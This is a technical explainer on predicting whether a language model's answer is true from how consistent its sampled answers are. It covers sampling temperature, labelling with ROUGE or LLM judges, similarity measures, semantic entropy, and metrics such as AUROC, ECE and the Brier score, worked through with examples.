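# Predicting whether a language model's answer is true from the consistency of its sampled answers

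## What the classifier estimates and how it is judged

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that continues a text one piece at a time. It usually answers factual questions fluently, whether or not the answers are true. Researchers call a fluent answer that is false or unsupported a hallucination. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, note that hallucinations have become harder to spot as models have grown more fluent.

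One way to predict whether a language model's answer is true is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the sampled answers. The answers are true more often when they agree in meaning. A consistency-based classifier measures how far they agree and uses those measurements to estimate the probability that the answer is true. The main case here is the Gaussian process classifier, which puts a probability distribution over smooth score functions and averages over it. Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes*, built one for models that handle only text and for models that also accept images.

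### Why agreement carries information about truth

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the question and the tokens already written. Sampling means picking the next token at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can lead to different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the picking is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so the answers are identical. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) point out in *Generating with Confidence* that methods based on comparing answers then give degenerate results.

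If the training text repeated a fact often and consistently, most of the probability should fall on different wordings of one answer. If it contained little or conflicting information, the probability spreads over several plausible answers, and any single answer is close to a guess. Because a question usually has one true answer and many false ones, wrong guesses tend to differ from each other.

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) named and tested this idea in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. In the version they consider most useful, a correct answer resembles the other sampled answers more than an incorrect answer does. They compared average similarities on eight datasets, which covered question answering, summarization and translating questions into database queries, and found the pattern was widespread. The claim is about averages,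 though, and a single question may supply too few answers for the difference to be statistically significant.

Sampled answers can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. Lin and colleagues give the example of the year the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl, as of 2023. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so both years are defensible, and a model that alternates between them isn't simply guessing.

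If *m* of *n* sampled answers share a meaning, the share *m*/*n* estimates how often the model gives that answer. This frequency need not equal the frequency with which such answers are true, so agreement among eight of ten answers does not necessarily mean the answer is 80% likely to be right. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Confidence Calibration for Large Language Models*, describe the common assumption that *m*/*n* is approximately the probability that the answer is correct, and reject it. They accept that this probability rises with *m*/*n*, and train a second model to learn the relation between the two.

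The share of samples that agree can be much higher than the rate at which the majority answer is correct. Ding (2026) audited this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using 265,000 samples from three OpenAI models in the gpt-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, an average of 89% of the largest model's samples agreed with its most common answer, but that answer was correct only 48% of the time. Even when at least 80% of the samples agreed, the answer was wrong in 48% of cases. For the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step, the error rate at the same level of agreement was 28%. No single downward correction to the share would therefore work, because the right correction depends on the model and how it is prompted. These models date from 2025, but a small check on Claude Opus 4.7 found a similar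 gap, with average agreement of 94% and a correct majority answer on 58% of questions.

Agreement was still informative in Ding's data. Its rank correlation with correctness was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. That is a weak signal in need of translation, and the translation is the classifier's job. (Some errors lie beyond its reach, because a model can give the same false answer in every sample.)

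### From a question to a probability

Suppose a model answers the question "Which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics?" ten times. Seven answers are St. Louis in various wordings, two are Chicago and one is Paris. A program compares the answers by meaning and summarizes the comparison in a few numbers, called consistency features. The simplest are the number of answers with each meaning, here 7, 2 and 1. Another is semantic entropy, which is low when most answers share one meaning and high when the answers are spread over many.

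The features go into a classifier already trained on other questions, with answers marked true or false. Suppose the leading answer was true in 55% of the training cases where the sampled answers split roughly 7–2–1. A good classifier then returns about 0.55 for the St. Louis answer, although that answer's share of the samples is 0.70.

Some systems assign a probability to the question, and others assign one to each answer. Hoche and colleagues draw twenty answers and label the whole set true if most are correct, so their classifier returns one probability per question. Li and colleagues label and score every answer separately, so St. Louis and Paris can receive different probabilities. Lin and colleagues make the same distinction, using "uncertainty" for the question and "confidence" for a particular answer.

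All of this needs only the text of the answers. Researchers call this black-box access, where the user sends text through a programming interface and gets text back. White-box methods need the model's weights or internal states. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, use "grey-box" for the case in between, where the user can also read the token probabilities. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs*, class GPT, Claude and Gemini as black boxes, so users of many leading models may be limited to methods that work on text alone. Lin and colleagues add that even when the weights are public, many models are too large for most people to run. A much smaller model on the user's own machine can compare the answers.

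Xiao and colleagues also list robustness to model upgrades as an advantage. The procedure still runs when the provider replaces the model, but a classifier fitted to the old model's answers may no longer give sound probabilities. Black-box users may also have little control over the sampling. According to OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface, the temperature a user sets has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7.

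### Uncertainty, truth and the reference answer

In the Olympic example, the model's uncertainty is easy to confuse with the truth of its answers. The uncertainty is the spread of the answers, the 7–2–1 split, which would be the same if the Games had taken place in Chicago. Whether an answer is true depends on what happened in 1904.

Researchers can rarely check directly whether an answer is true, so they train and test the classifier on labels that record whether the answer matches a reference answer stored with the question. These labels can be wrong, for example if a crude comparison rejects "Saint Louis, Missouri" because the reference is "St. Louis". The reference itself may also be wrong, and Ding suspects that a minority of the GPQA questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. Strictly speaking, the classifier estimates the probability of a match, which is a good estimate of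 the probability of truth only to the extent that the labels are accurate.

The classifier's estimate is itself uncertain, since an output of 0.55 may rest on hundreds of similar training cases or on hardly any. A Gaussian process classifier gives a standard deviation with each probability, and Hoche and colleagues stress that this standard deviation describes the classifier's confidence, not the language model's. These quantities are easy to confuse, and their own paper describes the classifier's output in two ways. The main text calls it the probability of correctness, which matches the training labels, while an appendix calls it the probability that the answers are similar.

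### Measuring the quality of the estimates

Estimates are judged on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to rank true answers above false ones. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines calibration as perfect when a fraction *c* of the answers given probability *c* are correct. The four usual measures weigh discrimination and calibration differently, which can be shown with an invented set of ten questions with one answer each. Six of the answers are true, so the base rate (the share of true answers) is 0.6.

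| Answer | Stated probability | True? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes |
| B | 0.90 | yes |
| C | 0.85 | no |
| D | 0.80 | yes |
| E | 0.70 | yes |
| F | 0.60 | yes |
| G | 0.45 | no |
| H | 0.35 | yes |
| I | 0.25 | no |
| J | 0.15 | no |

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. The six true and four false answers form 24 pairs of one true and one false answer. Two true answers rank above C, five above G, and all six above I and J, so 19 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79.

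**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts the answers into bins of similar stated probability and compares the average probability in each bin with the share of answers that are true:

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *N*) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in bin b, *N* is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of answers in the bin that are true, and conf(b) is the bin's average stated probability. With two bins split at 0.5, answers A to F have an average probability of 0.80 and a true share of 0.83, while G to J have an average probability of 0.30 and a true share of 0.25. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.033 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.04. With only ten answers, the ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins. A single bin gives an ECE of 0, and ten bins with one answer each give 0.34.

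**The Brier score**, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Answer A adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum, while C, which is false but was given a probability of 0.85, adds 0.7225. The average over the ten answers is 0.17, and lower is better. If an answer has probability *p* of being true and the classifier states *c*, the expected penalty is (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is zero only when *c* equals *p*, so the classifier gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

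**AUARC**, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, measures how much accuracy improves when the least certain answers are dropped, here those with the lowest stated probability. All ten answers together have an accuracy of 0.60. Dropping J raises it to 6/9, or 0.67, and dropping I as well raises it to 0.75. Dropping H, which is true, lowers it to 0.71. The average accuracy over all ten stages, down to A alone, is 0.78. Conventions vary, and the formula in *CUSP* (2026), which joins neighbouring points of the curve and stops before the last answer is dropped, gives 0.70 on the same data.

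AUARC also depends heavily on the language model's accuracy, as Huang and colleagues warn. In Lin and colleagues' experiments on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, a random ranking of GPT-3.5's answers scored 0.87 because most of the answers were right. A perfect ranking of answers from the weaker model OPT scored only 0.61. An AUARC is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding random and perfect values.

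The next table sets the example classifier beside three others on the same ten answers, with the two-bin ECE throughout.

| Estimates | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | AUARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example classifier | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| The same probabilities, halved | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Always 0.6, the base rate | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 1 if true, 0 if false | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

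Halving every probability does not change the order of the answers, so AUROC and AUARC stay the same while the ECE rises to 0.30. Always stating the base rate gives an ECE of zero, since 60% of the answers given 0.6 are true, but the estimates cannot distinguish one answer from another. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) criticizes ECE on the same grounds, noting that it is zero both for a perfect oracle and for an estimator that always states the base rate. The constant estimate of 0.6 would have an ECE near zero on new questions from the same task, apart from sampling noise, but an ECE of about 0.3 on a task where only 30% of answers are true.

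*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger version of this comparison, with 100,000 simulated questions and ten answers to each. Always stating the average gave an ECE of 0.00, an AUROC of 0.50 and a Brier score of 0.25. An estimator that used each question's exact difficulty and ignored the answer had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A classifier that returns one probability per question, as that of Hoche and colleagues does, can therefore score well on both ECE and AUROC by separating easy questions from hard ones, without being able to tell a true answer from a false answer to the same question.

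## Sampling the answers and labelling them

The classifier's training set consists of questions with reference answers, several sampled answers to each question, and labels that mark answers true or false. The sampling temperature and the labelling rule affect what the classifier's output means. Changing either produces a classifier that gives a different probability for the same question.

### The number of answers and the temperature

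Hoche and colleagues draw 20 answers at temperature 1.0. At each step, they limit the model to the 50 most probable tokens, then to the smallest set of the likeliest ones that together hold 90% of the probability, which keeps out rare and garbled continuations. Li and colleagues draw 30 answers at temperature 0.6. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, uses 10 answers at temperature 1.0 and one more at 0.1 to represent the answer a user would see.

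Sampled answers agree more often at a lower temperature. A temperature of *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the answer to the Olympic question depends on a single token, with probabilities of 0.70 for St. Louis, 0.20 for Chicago and 0.10 for Paris at temperature 1.0. At 0.6 these become 0.86, 0.11 and 0.03. The model is the same, but ten answers would now split roughly 9–1–0 instead of 7–2–1. A classifier trained on answers sampled at one temperature therefore needs answers sampled at the same temperature when it is used.

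Sampling more answers makes the estimate of each answer's probability more precise. If the model gives an answer with probability *p*, that answer's share of *n* samples has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For *p* = 0.7, the standard error is 0.20 with five answers, 0.14 with ten, 0.10 with 20, 0.08 with 30 and 0.06 with 50. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

The experimental results are mostly consistent with this. Li and colleagues varied the number of answers from 10 to 50 and saw a slight improvement that soon levelled off. *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2024) samples five answers to each of several versions of a prompt and trains a logistic regression on the results. Sampling three answers per version instead required 40% fewer calls and made the confidence estimates only slightly worse.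 AUROC fell by a little under 0.02 on average over 20 combinations of dataset and model, and never by more than 0.03, while ECE rose by at most 0.02.

Extra calls helped more in *UHP Detection* (Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. It compares a model's replies to altered images and to reworded and negated statements. On the AMBER benchmark, going from 10 calls to 30 raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.78 for InstructBLIP, from 0.82 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.76 to 0.81 for InternVL. The additional calls included new alterations as well as more replies, which may explain why the gains were larger than those from sampling the same prompt again. With 400 test questions, some of the difference could also be chance.

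Most rival methods in that study use 10 or 11 calls, so Ezzati and colleagues also compare them with their own method at 10 calls. But the rivals' scores in this comparison match those the paper reports for the PhD benchmark rather than for AMBER. With the rivals' AMBER scores instead, the method still beats the best of them, but its lead narrows from 0.11 to 0.06 AUROC on Qwen2.5-VL and widens from 0.07 to 0.14 on InternVL.

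Labelling is done once, but sampling has to be repeated for every question the classifier handles in use. Li and colleagues needed about two seconds per question to sample 30 answers from models with seven or eight billion parameters on a data-centre graphics processor, and they note that parallel sampling would shorten this. The full version of Ezzati and colleagues' method takes 30 calls to the model under test and three to a small language model that writes the statements.

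### Changing the prompt

Repeated draws from one prompt are the simplest way to sample. Pedapati and colleagues take five such answers: one by always choosing the most probable token, one by beam search (which keeps several partial answers in play and returns the most probable), and three at random. They then change the prompt in four ways and take five answers for each, which makes 25 in all:

- translating the text into French and back
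- reordering sentences that contain names
- repeating one of those sentences
- removing common words such as "the" and "are".

If the question comes with a passage, the researchers change the passage but not the question. The changes preserve the passage's meaning, so a model that can answer the question should keep giving the same answer. In the paper's example, the passage is about the Normans and the question is which country Normandy is in. The model answers Iceland after the translation, Denmark after the reordering and Norway after the removal of common words.

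Pedapati and colleagues checked whether the changes preserve meaning with an entailment model, a program that predicts whether one text follows from another. On the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, over 99% of the changed prompts followed from the originals. They didn't test whether the originals also followed from the changed prompts, so the check would miss a change that deletes information needed to answer the question.

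It is less clear whether changing the prompt improves the estimates. In Pedapati and colleagues' classifier for SQuAD, agreement among answers to reordered passages carried the most weight for all four language models. On TriviaQA, which has no passages, plain resampling carried the most weight. Their classifier beat untrained consistency scores on nearly every dataset, and it stayed ahead when both used the same number of calls. The number of calls therefore doesn't explain the advantage, which could come from the changed prompts or from training on labels.

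Li and colleagues tested the effect of rewording the question while holding the total at 30 answers. They compared 30 answers to the original question with ten answers to each of three rephrasings by GPT-4. AUROC rose in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset and fell in the other four, never by more than 0.011, and ECE never changed by more than 0.004. On this evidence, the differences are too small to justify the extra call to GPT-4.

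### Marking answers true or false

*TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that offers the usual labelling methods: exact match, measures of word overlap, and a second language model as judge. The most common overlap measure is ROUGE-L. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has *L* words, the answer has *a* words and the reference has *r* words, the score is 2*L*/(*a* + *r*). Pedapati and colleagues count an answer as true when its score is above 0.3, as do Li and colleagues on most of their datasets.

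The Olympic question shows how this goes wrong. With the reference "St. Louis", the ten-word answer "The 1904 Summer Olympics were held in St. Louis, Missouri" scores 4/12, or 0.33, and passes. Adding the true detail "after moving from Chicago" lowers the score to 4/16, or 0.25, so the answer fails. The false answer "St. Paul" shares one of its two words with the reference, so it scores 0.50 and passes.

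Li and colleagues checked their ROUGE labels by hand on 600 questions from each of three datasets. The labels were right 96% of the time on TriviaQA, 92% on CoQA (questions in a conversation about a passage) and 89% on HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several passages). They took this as a sign that the labels were reliable.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) later compared ROUGE-L with a human annotator's labels for 900 answers from three small open models, and the results were much less favourable. The questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. Even with a threshold tuned on part of the data and applied to the rest, ROUGE-L mislabelled between 24% and 31% of each model's answers. The best thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.10, which suggests that the answers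 were long, since a two-word reference inside a 55-word answer scores 0.07. The annotation standard was also strict, because one false detail made the whole answer false. ROUGE labels may therefore be tolerable for answers of a few words but poor for anything longer.

Errors that depend on length can also flatter a detector. According to *The Illusion of Progress*, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 whether or not they were true. Several detectors also respond to length. One is Eigenscore, which uses eigenvalues computed from the model's internal states, and its correlation with answer length was above 0.8 for both models tested. Such a detector looks good against ROUGE labels partly because both react to long answers. On answers by the model Mistral to real search queries, Eigenscore's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.67 when a language model's labels replaced the ROUGE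 labels. Semantic entropy fell from 0.84 to 0.73. For perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model's own words were, the drop was from 0.85 to 0.58. (The paper's headline figure of 45.9% for that drop divides by the lower score. Measured from the starting score, it is 31%.)

The effect varied with the model. For Llama, semantic entropy's average AUROC over three datasets barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.76. Showing the models five examples of the desired answer format narrowed the gap between the two kinds of label for most detectors. Most of Pedapati and colleagues' question-answering prompts asked for fewer than five words, which was a similar safeguard.

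A language model used as a judge can recognize a paraphrase, but its labels depend on the standard set in the prompt. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish an answer that the reference fully supports from one that contains nothing false. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference meets only the second standard. When prompted to check for support, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 marked as false 144 of the 147 Mistral answers that the annotator had marked true. When prompted to check for factual correctness, it marked 40 of them as false. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was much less sensitive to the wording, making 28 such errors with the first prompt and 24 with the second.

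The size of the judge also matters. Under the factual-correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B labelled 117 of Mistral's 153 false answers as true. Hoche and colleagues use the closely related Llama-3.1-8B as their judge and ask it whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected one. They cite earlier work as evidence that its judgements agree with people's. Short answers about images are probably easier to judge than the long ones in the audit, but in their text-only experiments Llama-3.1-8B also generated the answers it judged.

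Human labels are the best standard available, though people disagree too. Researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two annotators reached 0.81 on a subset of Valjakka and colleagues' answers. The best combination of judge and prompt reached 0.78 against the main annotator, and tuned ROUGE-L reached 0.35 to 0.47. Valjakka and colleagues recommend checking automatic labels against a small human-labelled set before relying on them.

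Refusals need their own labelling rule. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations. Under that rule, if a model replies "I don't know" ten times, the classifier receives an example of perfect agreement labelled false. *CHORD* (2026), which describes another hallucination detector, uses a judge to sort answers into correct, hallucinated and abstaining, then reduces these to two classes. With the extra category, a researcher can at least count the refusals and leave them out of the training set.

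Answers are easier to label in some tasks than in others. Ezzati and colleagues use yes-or-no questions, so they can label each answer just by comparing it with the stored one. They say the main obstacle to extending their method to open-ended text is the lack of accurate automatic labels. Long answers are harder to label because they may mix true and false claims. The library of Yaldiz and colleagues splits a long answer into separate claims and labels each with the help of a Google search.

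### One label per answer or one per question

Li and colleagues label every answer, and Hoche and colleagues label the whole set by majority vote. Pedapati and colleagues label only the model's response to the original prompt and use the other answers to compute features.

The majority-vote label can differ from the label of the most common answer. Suppose nine of 20 answers are St. Louis, six are Chicago and five are Paris. St. Louis is the most common answer and it is true, but the other 11 answers are false, so the question is labelled false. If 11 answers were true and nine were false, the question would be labelled true, although an answer picked at random from the set would be false 45% of the time. A probability learned from these labels is the chance that most of the sampled answers are true. A user who sees a single answer needs to know the chance that it is true, so the label should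 be based on that answer.

Labelling every answer gives more labels per question, but the labels are not independent. Thirty answers to one question often repeat two or three meanings, so they provide less evidence about how agreement relates to truth than single answers to 30 different questions would. All the answers to a question also have to go in the same set, training or test. Otherwise the classifier would be tested on near-copies of its training examples.

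### How label errors change the probabilities

Suppose that labels flip at random with probability *e*. If an answer has probability *p* of being true, the chance that its label reads true is

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*.

Random label errors pull the classifier's estimates towards 0.5 without changing their order. Li and colleagues found an error rate of *e* = 0.08 on CoQA. At that rate, the classifier learns about 0.88 when the true probability is 0.95, because 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.878. A true probability of 0.05 becomes 0.12, and 0.50 does not change.

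A test on labels with the same errors will not reveal the problem. About 88% of the answers given a probability of 0.88 are labelled true, so the ECE is near zero even though 95% of those answers are actually true.

Judges seldom mislabel true and false answers at the same rate. If a judge marks 20% of true answers false and only 2% of false answers true, an estimated probability of 0.95 becomes 0.76 and one of 0.50 becomes 0.41, so nearly all the estimates shift downwards. If the errors also depend on something the features reflect, such as answer length, the order of the estimates changes too.

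The choice of labels had a moderate effect in Li and colleagues' study. Their classifier for Llama 3 had an AUROC of 0.80 on TriviaQA when tested on the human labels and 0.86 when tested on the ROUGE labels. On CoQA, its AUROC was 0.77 with either kind, and ECE was about 0.04 or lower on all three datasets. Raising the ROUGE threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered AUROC from 0.82 to 0.80 and raised ECE from 0.023 to 0.031. In Pedapati and colleagues' study, judging summaries with GPT-4 instead of ROUGE raised AUROC by 0.04 to 0.07, so better labels can also improve a classifier's measured performance.

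### How many labelled questions are needed

Each of the three studies trained classifiers on sets of different sizes. The table gives results from Hoche and colleagues on VizWiz (questions about photographs), Li and colleagues on TriviaQA with Llama 3, and Pedapati and colleagues on TriviaQA with Llama 2. Because the tasks and models differ, results are comparable only within a column.

| Training questions | VizWiz: AUROC | VizWiz: ECE | Llama 3: AUROC | Llama 3: ECE | Llama 2: AUROC | Llama 2: ECE |
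|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.773 | 0.314 | 0.812 | 0.082 | – | – |
| 200 | 0.800 | 0.293 | – | – | – | – |
| 250 | – | – | – | – | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| 300 | – | – | 0.836 | 0.062 | – | – |
| 500 | 0.811 | 0.292 | 0.842 | 0.059 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.816 | 0.293 | 0.853 | 0.047 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 4,000 | – | – | 0.860 | 0.029 | – | – |
| 10,000 | 0.828 | 0.319 | – | – | – | – |

Training on a few hundred questions is enough to get most of the discrimination. On VizWiz, 200 questions gave an AUROC of 0.800, just above the best untrained score's 0.791, while 100 questions gave less than 0.791. Increasing from 200 questions to the full 10,000 added only 0.028. Across 16 combinations of dataset and model, Pedapati and colleagues found gains of at most 0.07, and usually 0.03 or less, from increasing 250 questions to 1,000.

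The small number of features helps the classifier learn from few training questions. Li and colleagues ran the same experiment with APRICOT, a method that fine-tunes a language model to predict from the text whether an answer is correct. APRICOT reached an AUROC of 0.61 with 100 training questions and 0.74 with 4,000, both lower than the consistency-based classifier's AUROC with 100.

Calibration behaved differently. In Li and colleagues' experiment, ECE kept falling as the number of labelled questions rose to 4,000, where it was about a third of its starting value. On VizWiz it stayed near 0.3 however many labelled questions were used, so a shortage of labels cannot explain the error there.

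With 20 answers per question, labelling the full VizWiz training set required 200,000 judgements, while 200 questions require 4,000, few enough for people to make or at least to check. The labelled set also needs enough of both true and false answers. Pedapati and colleagues note that their method needs at least some responses close to the reference answer. A very accurate model may produce too few false answers. If 95% of its answers are true, labelling one answer for each of 200 questions yields only about ten false ones to learn from.

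## Turning a set of answers into features

A classifier needs the same number of numerical features for every question. Most methods produce them in two steps. They compare the sampled answers in pairs to fill a similarity matrix, then summarize the matrix in one or more consistency features. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that researchers have put most of their effort into summarizing the matrix and have compared the answers with programs built for other purposes.

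Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of France?" five times:

1. Paris.
2. It is Paris.
3. The capital of France is Paris.
4. The capital of France is Lyon.
5. Marseille.

A person sees at once that the answers split 3–1–1. A program has to work this out from the ten pairs.

### Comparing two answers

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Implication can hold in only one direction. For example, "Paris, on the Seine" implies "Paris", but not the reverse. Two answers therefore count as equivalent only if each implies the other. The program usually puts the question before each answer, because "Paris" alone implies very little.

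A sentence encoder turns each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If all the vectors have length 1, the cosine is their dot product.

Encoders need fewer runs than entailment models. Twenty answers form 190 pairs, so an entailment model has to run 380 times to compare each pair in both directions, while an encoder runs 20 times. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi measured more than a second per question for entailment and 0.03 to 0.04 seconds for their encoder. The saving can be much smaller in practice. When they timed questions about images, their whole procedure, including the classifier, took 0.66 seconds, and semantic entropy with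 an entailment model took 0.72 seconds.

Both kinds of comparison make systematic mistakes. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi collected pairs of answers that should be easy to judge and recorded the average similarity. They also tested an encoder they had trained for the task and the language model's hidden states, which are the internal vectors it computes while writing.

| Pair of answers | Same fact? | Entailment model | General encoder | Hidden states | Trained encoder |
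|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true answer and a copy with the key fact changed | no | – | 0.91 | – | 0.45 |
| A true and a false answer with the same last four words | no | – | – | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| The shortest and the longest true answer | yes | 0.29 | – | – | 0.80 |
| A full sentence and the bare name | yes | 0.27 | 0.36 | – | 0.57 |

The entailment model fails when one answer contains more information than the other. "Charles Darwin" does not imply that Darwin published *The Origin of Species* in 1859, so the model treats a longer answer with that fact as different. The general encoder responds mainly to topic and wording. Its similarity scores averaged 0.91 for pairs of sentences that contradict each other and 0.36 for a sentence and a name that agree. In the French example, it could easily rate answer 3 (Paris) as more similar to answer 4 (Lyon) than to answer 1 (Paris). These pairs are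 extreme cases by design, so the averages overstate the errors on ordinary answers.

To train their encoder, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi sampled ten answers to each of 3,160 questions and had a second language model mark each answer true or false. The encoder learned to place true answers to the same question close together and true and false answers far apart, because two true answers should state the same fact and a true and a false answer should not. The resulting score measures whether two answers say the same thing, even if both are false. Two wordings of "Paris" as the capital of France scored 0.975, and two wordings of "Madrid" scored 0.980.

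Replacing the usual comparison with this encoder raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.61 to 0.73 over 18 combinations of model and dataset, and that of a score based on eigenvalues from 0.68 to 0.76. When the false answers used in training came from other questions instead of the same one, the eigenvalue score's AUROC was only 0.71, presumably because the encoder could separate them by topic. Leaving the question out of the input lowered AUROC less, from 0.76 to 0.74.

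The gain was probably larger partly because the test did not limit answer length, which suited entailment models badly. In that test, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.58 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.82 in Hoche and colleagues' earlier work, which used a different model and labelling rule. Still, Lin and colleagues had already found that the choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice of graph measure, and that entailment worked better than the absence of contradiction. For example, when asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating, a model gave answers that included "There's no cure" and "a large flock of birds". These do not contradict each other, so a contradiction-based score wrongly indicated low uncertainty.

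### Counting meanings and shared words

The simplest feature is the number of meaning clusters, which is 3 in the French example. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes the usual clustering procedure, in which an answer joins a cluster if it and the cluster's representative imply each other, and otherwise starts a new cluster.

The number of clusters can depend on the order of the answers, because two answers that both match a third do not always match each other. Suppose the entailment model matches answer 2 with answers 1 and 3, but does not match 1 with 3 because they differ in length. If answer 1 comes first, it represents the cluster, so answer 3 starts another and there are four clusters in total. If answer 2 comes first, all three Paris answers fall into one cluster and the total is three.

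With an encoder, a program can put two answers in the same cluster when their similarity exceeds a threshold. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the similarity is 0.9 between any two Paris answers and 0.3 between all other pairs, although the table of failures suggests real similarities are less tidy. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.9 gives the right three clusters, a lower one puts all five answers together, and a higher one separates them all. On real data, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi used a threshold of 0.5 in their main tests, and AUROC for entropy over cluster shares ranged from 0.66 at a threshold of 0.3 to 0.75 at 0.7.

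In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) choose the number of clusters separately for each question, looking for clusters that are compact and well separated. Each cluster has one of the sampled answers at its centre, so a person can inspect it. They report little loss compared with entailment clustering on five datasets and four models. Their method needs labels, because they tune two settings for AUROC on each combination of model and dataset. As they describe it, the search also starts at two clusters unless the vectors are almost identical, so it would split ten different wordings of a single answer.

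*Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) was less favourable to embeddings, and found that entailment clustering beat three types of embedding in most configurations. But the embedding methods were crude. They used either a fixed similarity threshold or a fixed number of clusters (two, three or four), and any such number is wrong when all the sampled answers mean the same thing.

Average word overlap can be computed without a second model. Pedapati and colleagues compute the ROUGE score of every pair of answers and use the average as a feature, alongside the number of meaning clusters. In the French example, the average ROUGE-L score is 0.23, and answers 3 and 4 have the highest score of any pair, 0.83, even though they contradict each other. If the model had written all five answers as "The capital of France is …", the average would be 0.88, and the split would still be 3–1–1.

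Word overlap can also miss similarities in meaning. In an example from Pedapati and colleagues, the answers "excellent", "great", "fantastic", "bad" and "subpar" form two meaning clusters but share no words, so their average overlap is zero. Lin and colleagues tested a related measure, Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words two answers share by the number of distinct words in the two answers combined. It ignores word order and can miss the effect of a "not".

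### Semantic entropy

The number of clusters is the same for a 3–1–1 split as for 18–1–1. Semantic entropy takes the sizes into account. If cluster *k* holds a share *p*<sub>k</sub> of the answers, then

SE = −Σ *p*<sub>k</sub> ln *p*<sub>k</sub>.

In the French example, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all five answers agreed and ln 5 = 1.61 if all five differed.

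Raveendran and colleagues note that merging different meanings into one cluster makes the entropy too low, and splitting paraphrases across clusters makes it too high. Putting answer 3 in its own cluster raises the entropy from 0.95 to 1.33. Putting Lyon in the Paris cluster because answers 3 and 4 are worded alike lowers it from 0.95 to 0.50.

If token probabilities are available, *p*<sub>k</sub> can instead be the total probability of the answers in the cluster, divided by the total for all sampled answers. Suppose the five answers have probabilities of 0.30, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02. The Paris cluster then has a share of 0.93, and the entropy falls to 0.31. Much of that drop comes from the one-word answer "Paris", since the probability of a short answer is a product of fewer token probabilities.

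Users who see only text seem to lose little by counting answers. Hoche and colleagues tested four models that accept images, and the two versions differed in average AUROC by about 0.001 for three models and by 0.026 for the fourth.

### Graph measures and kernel language entropy

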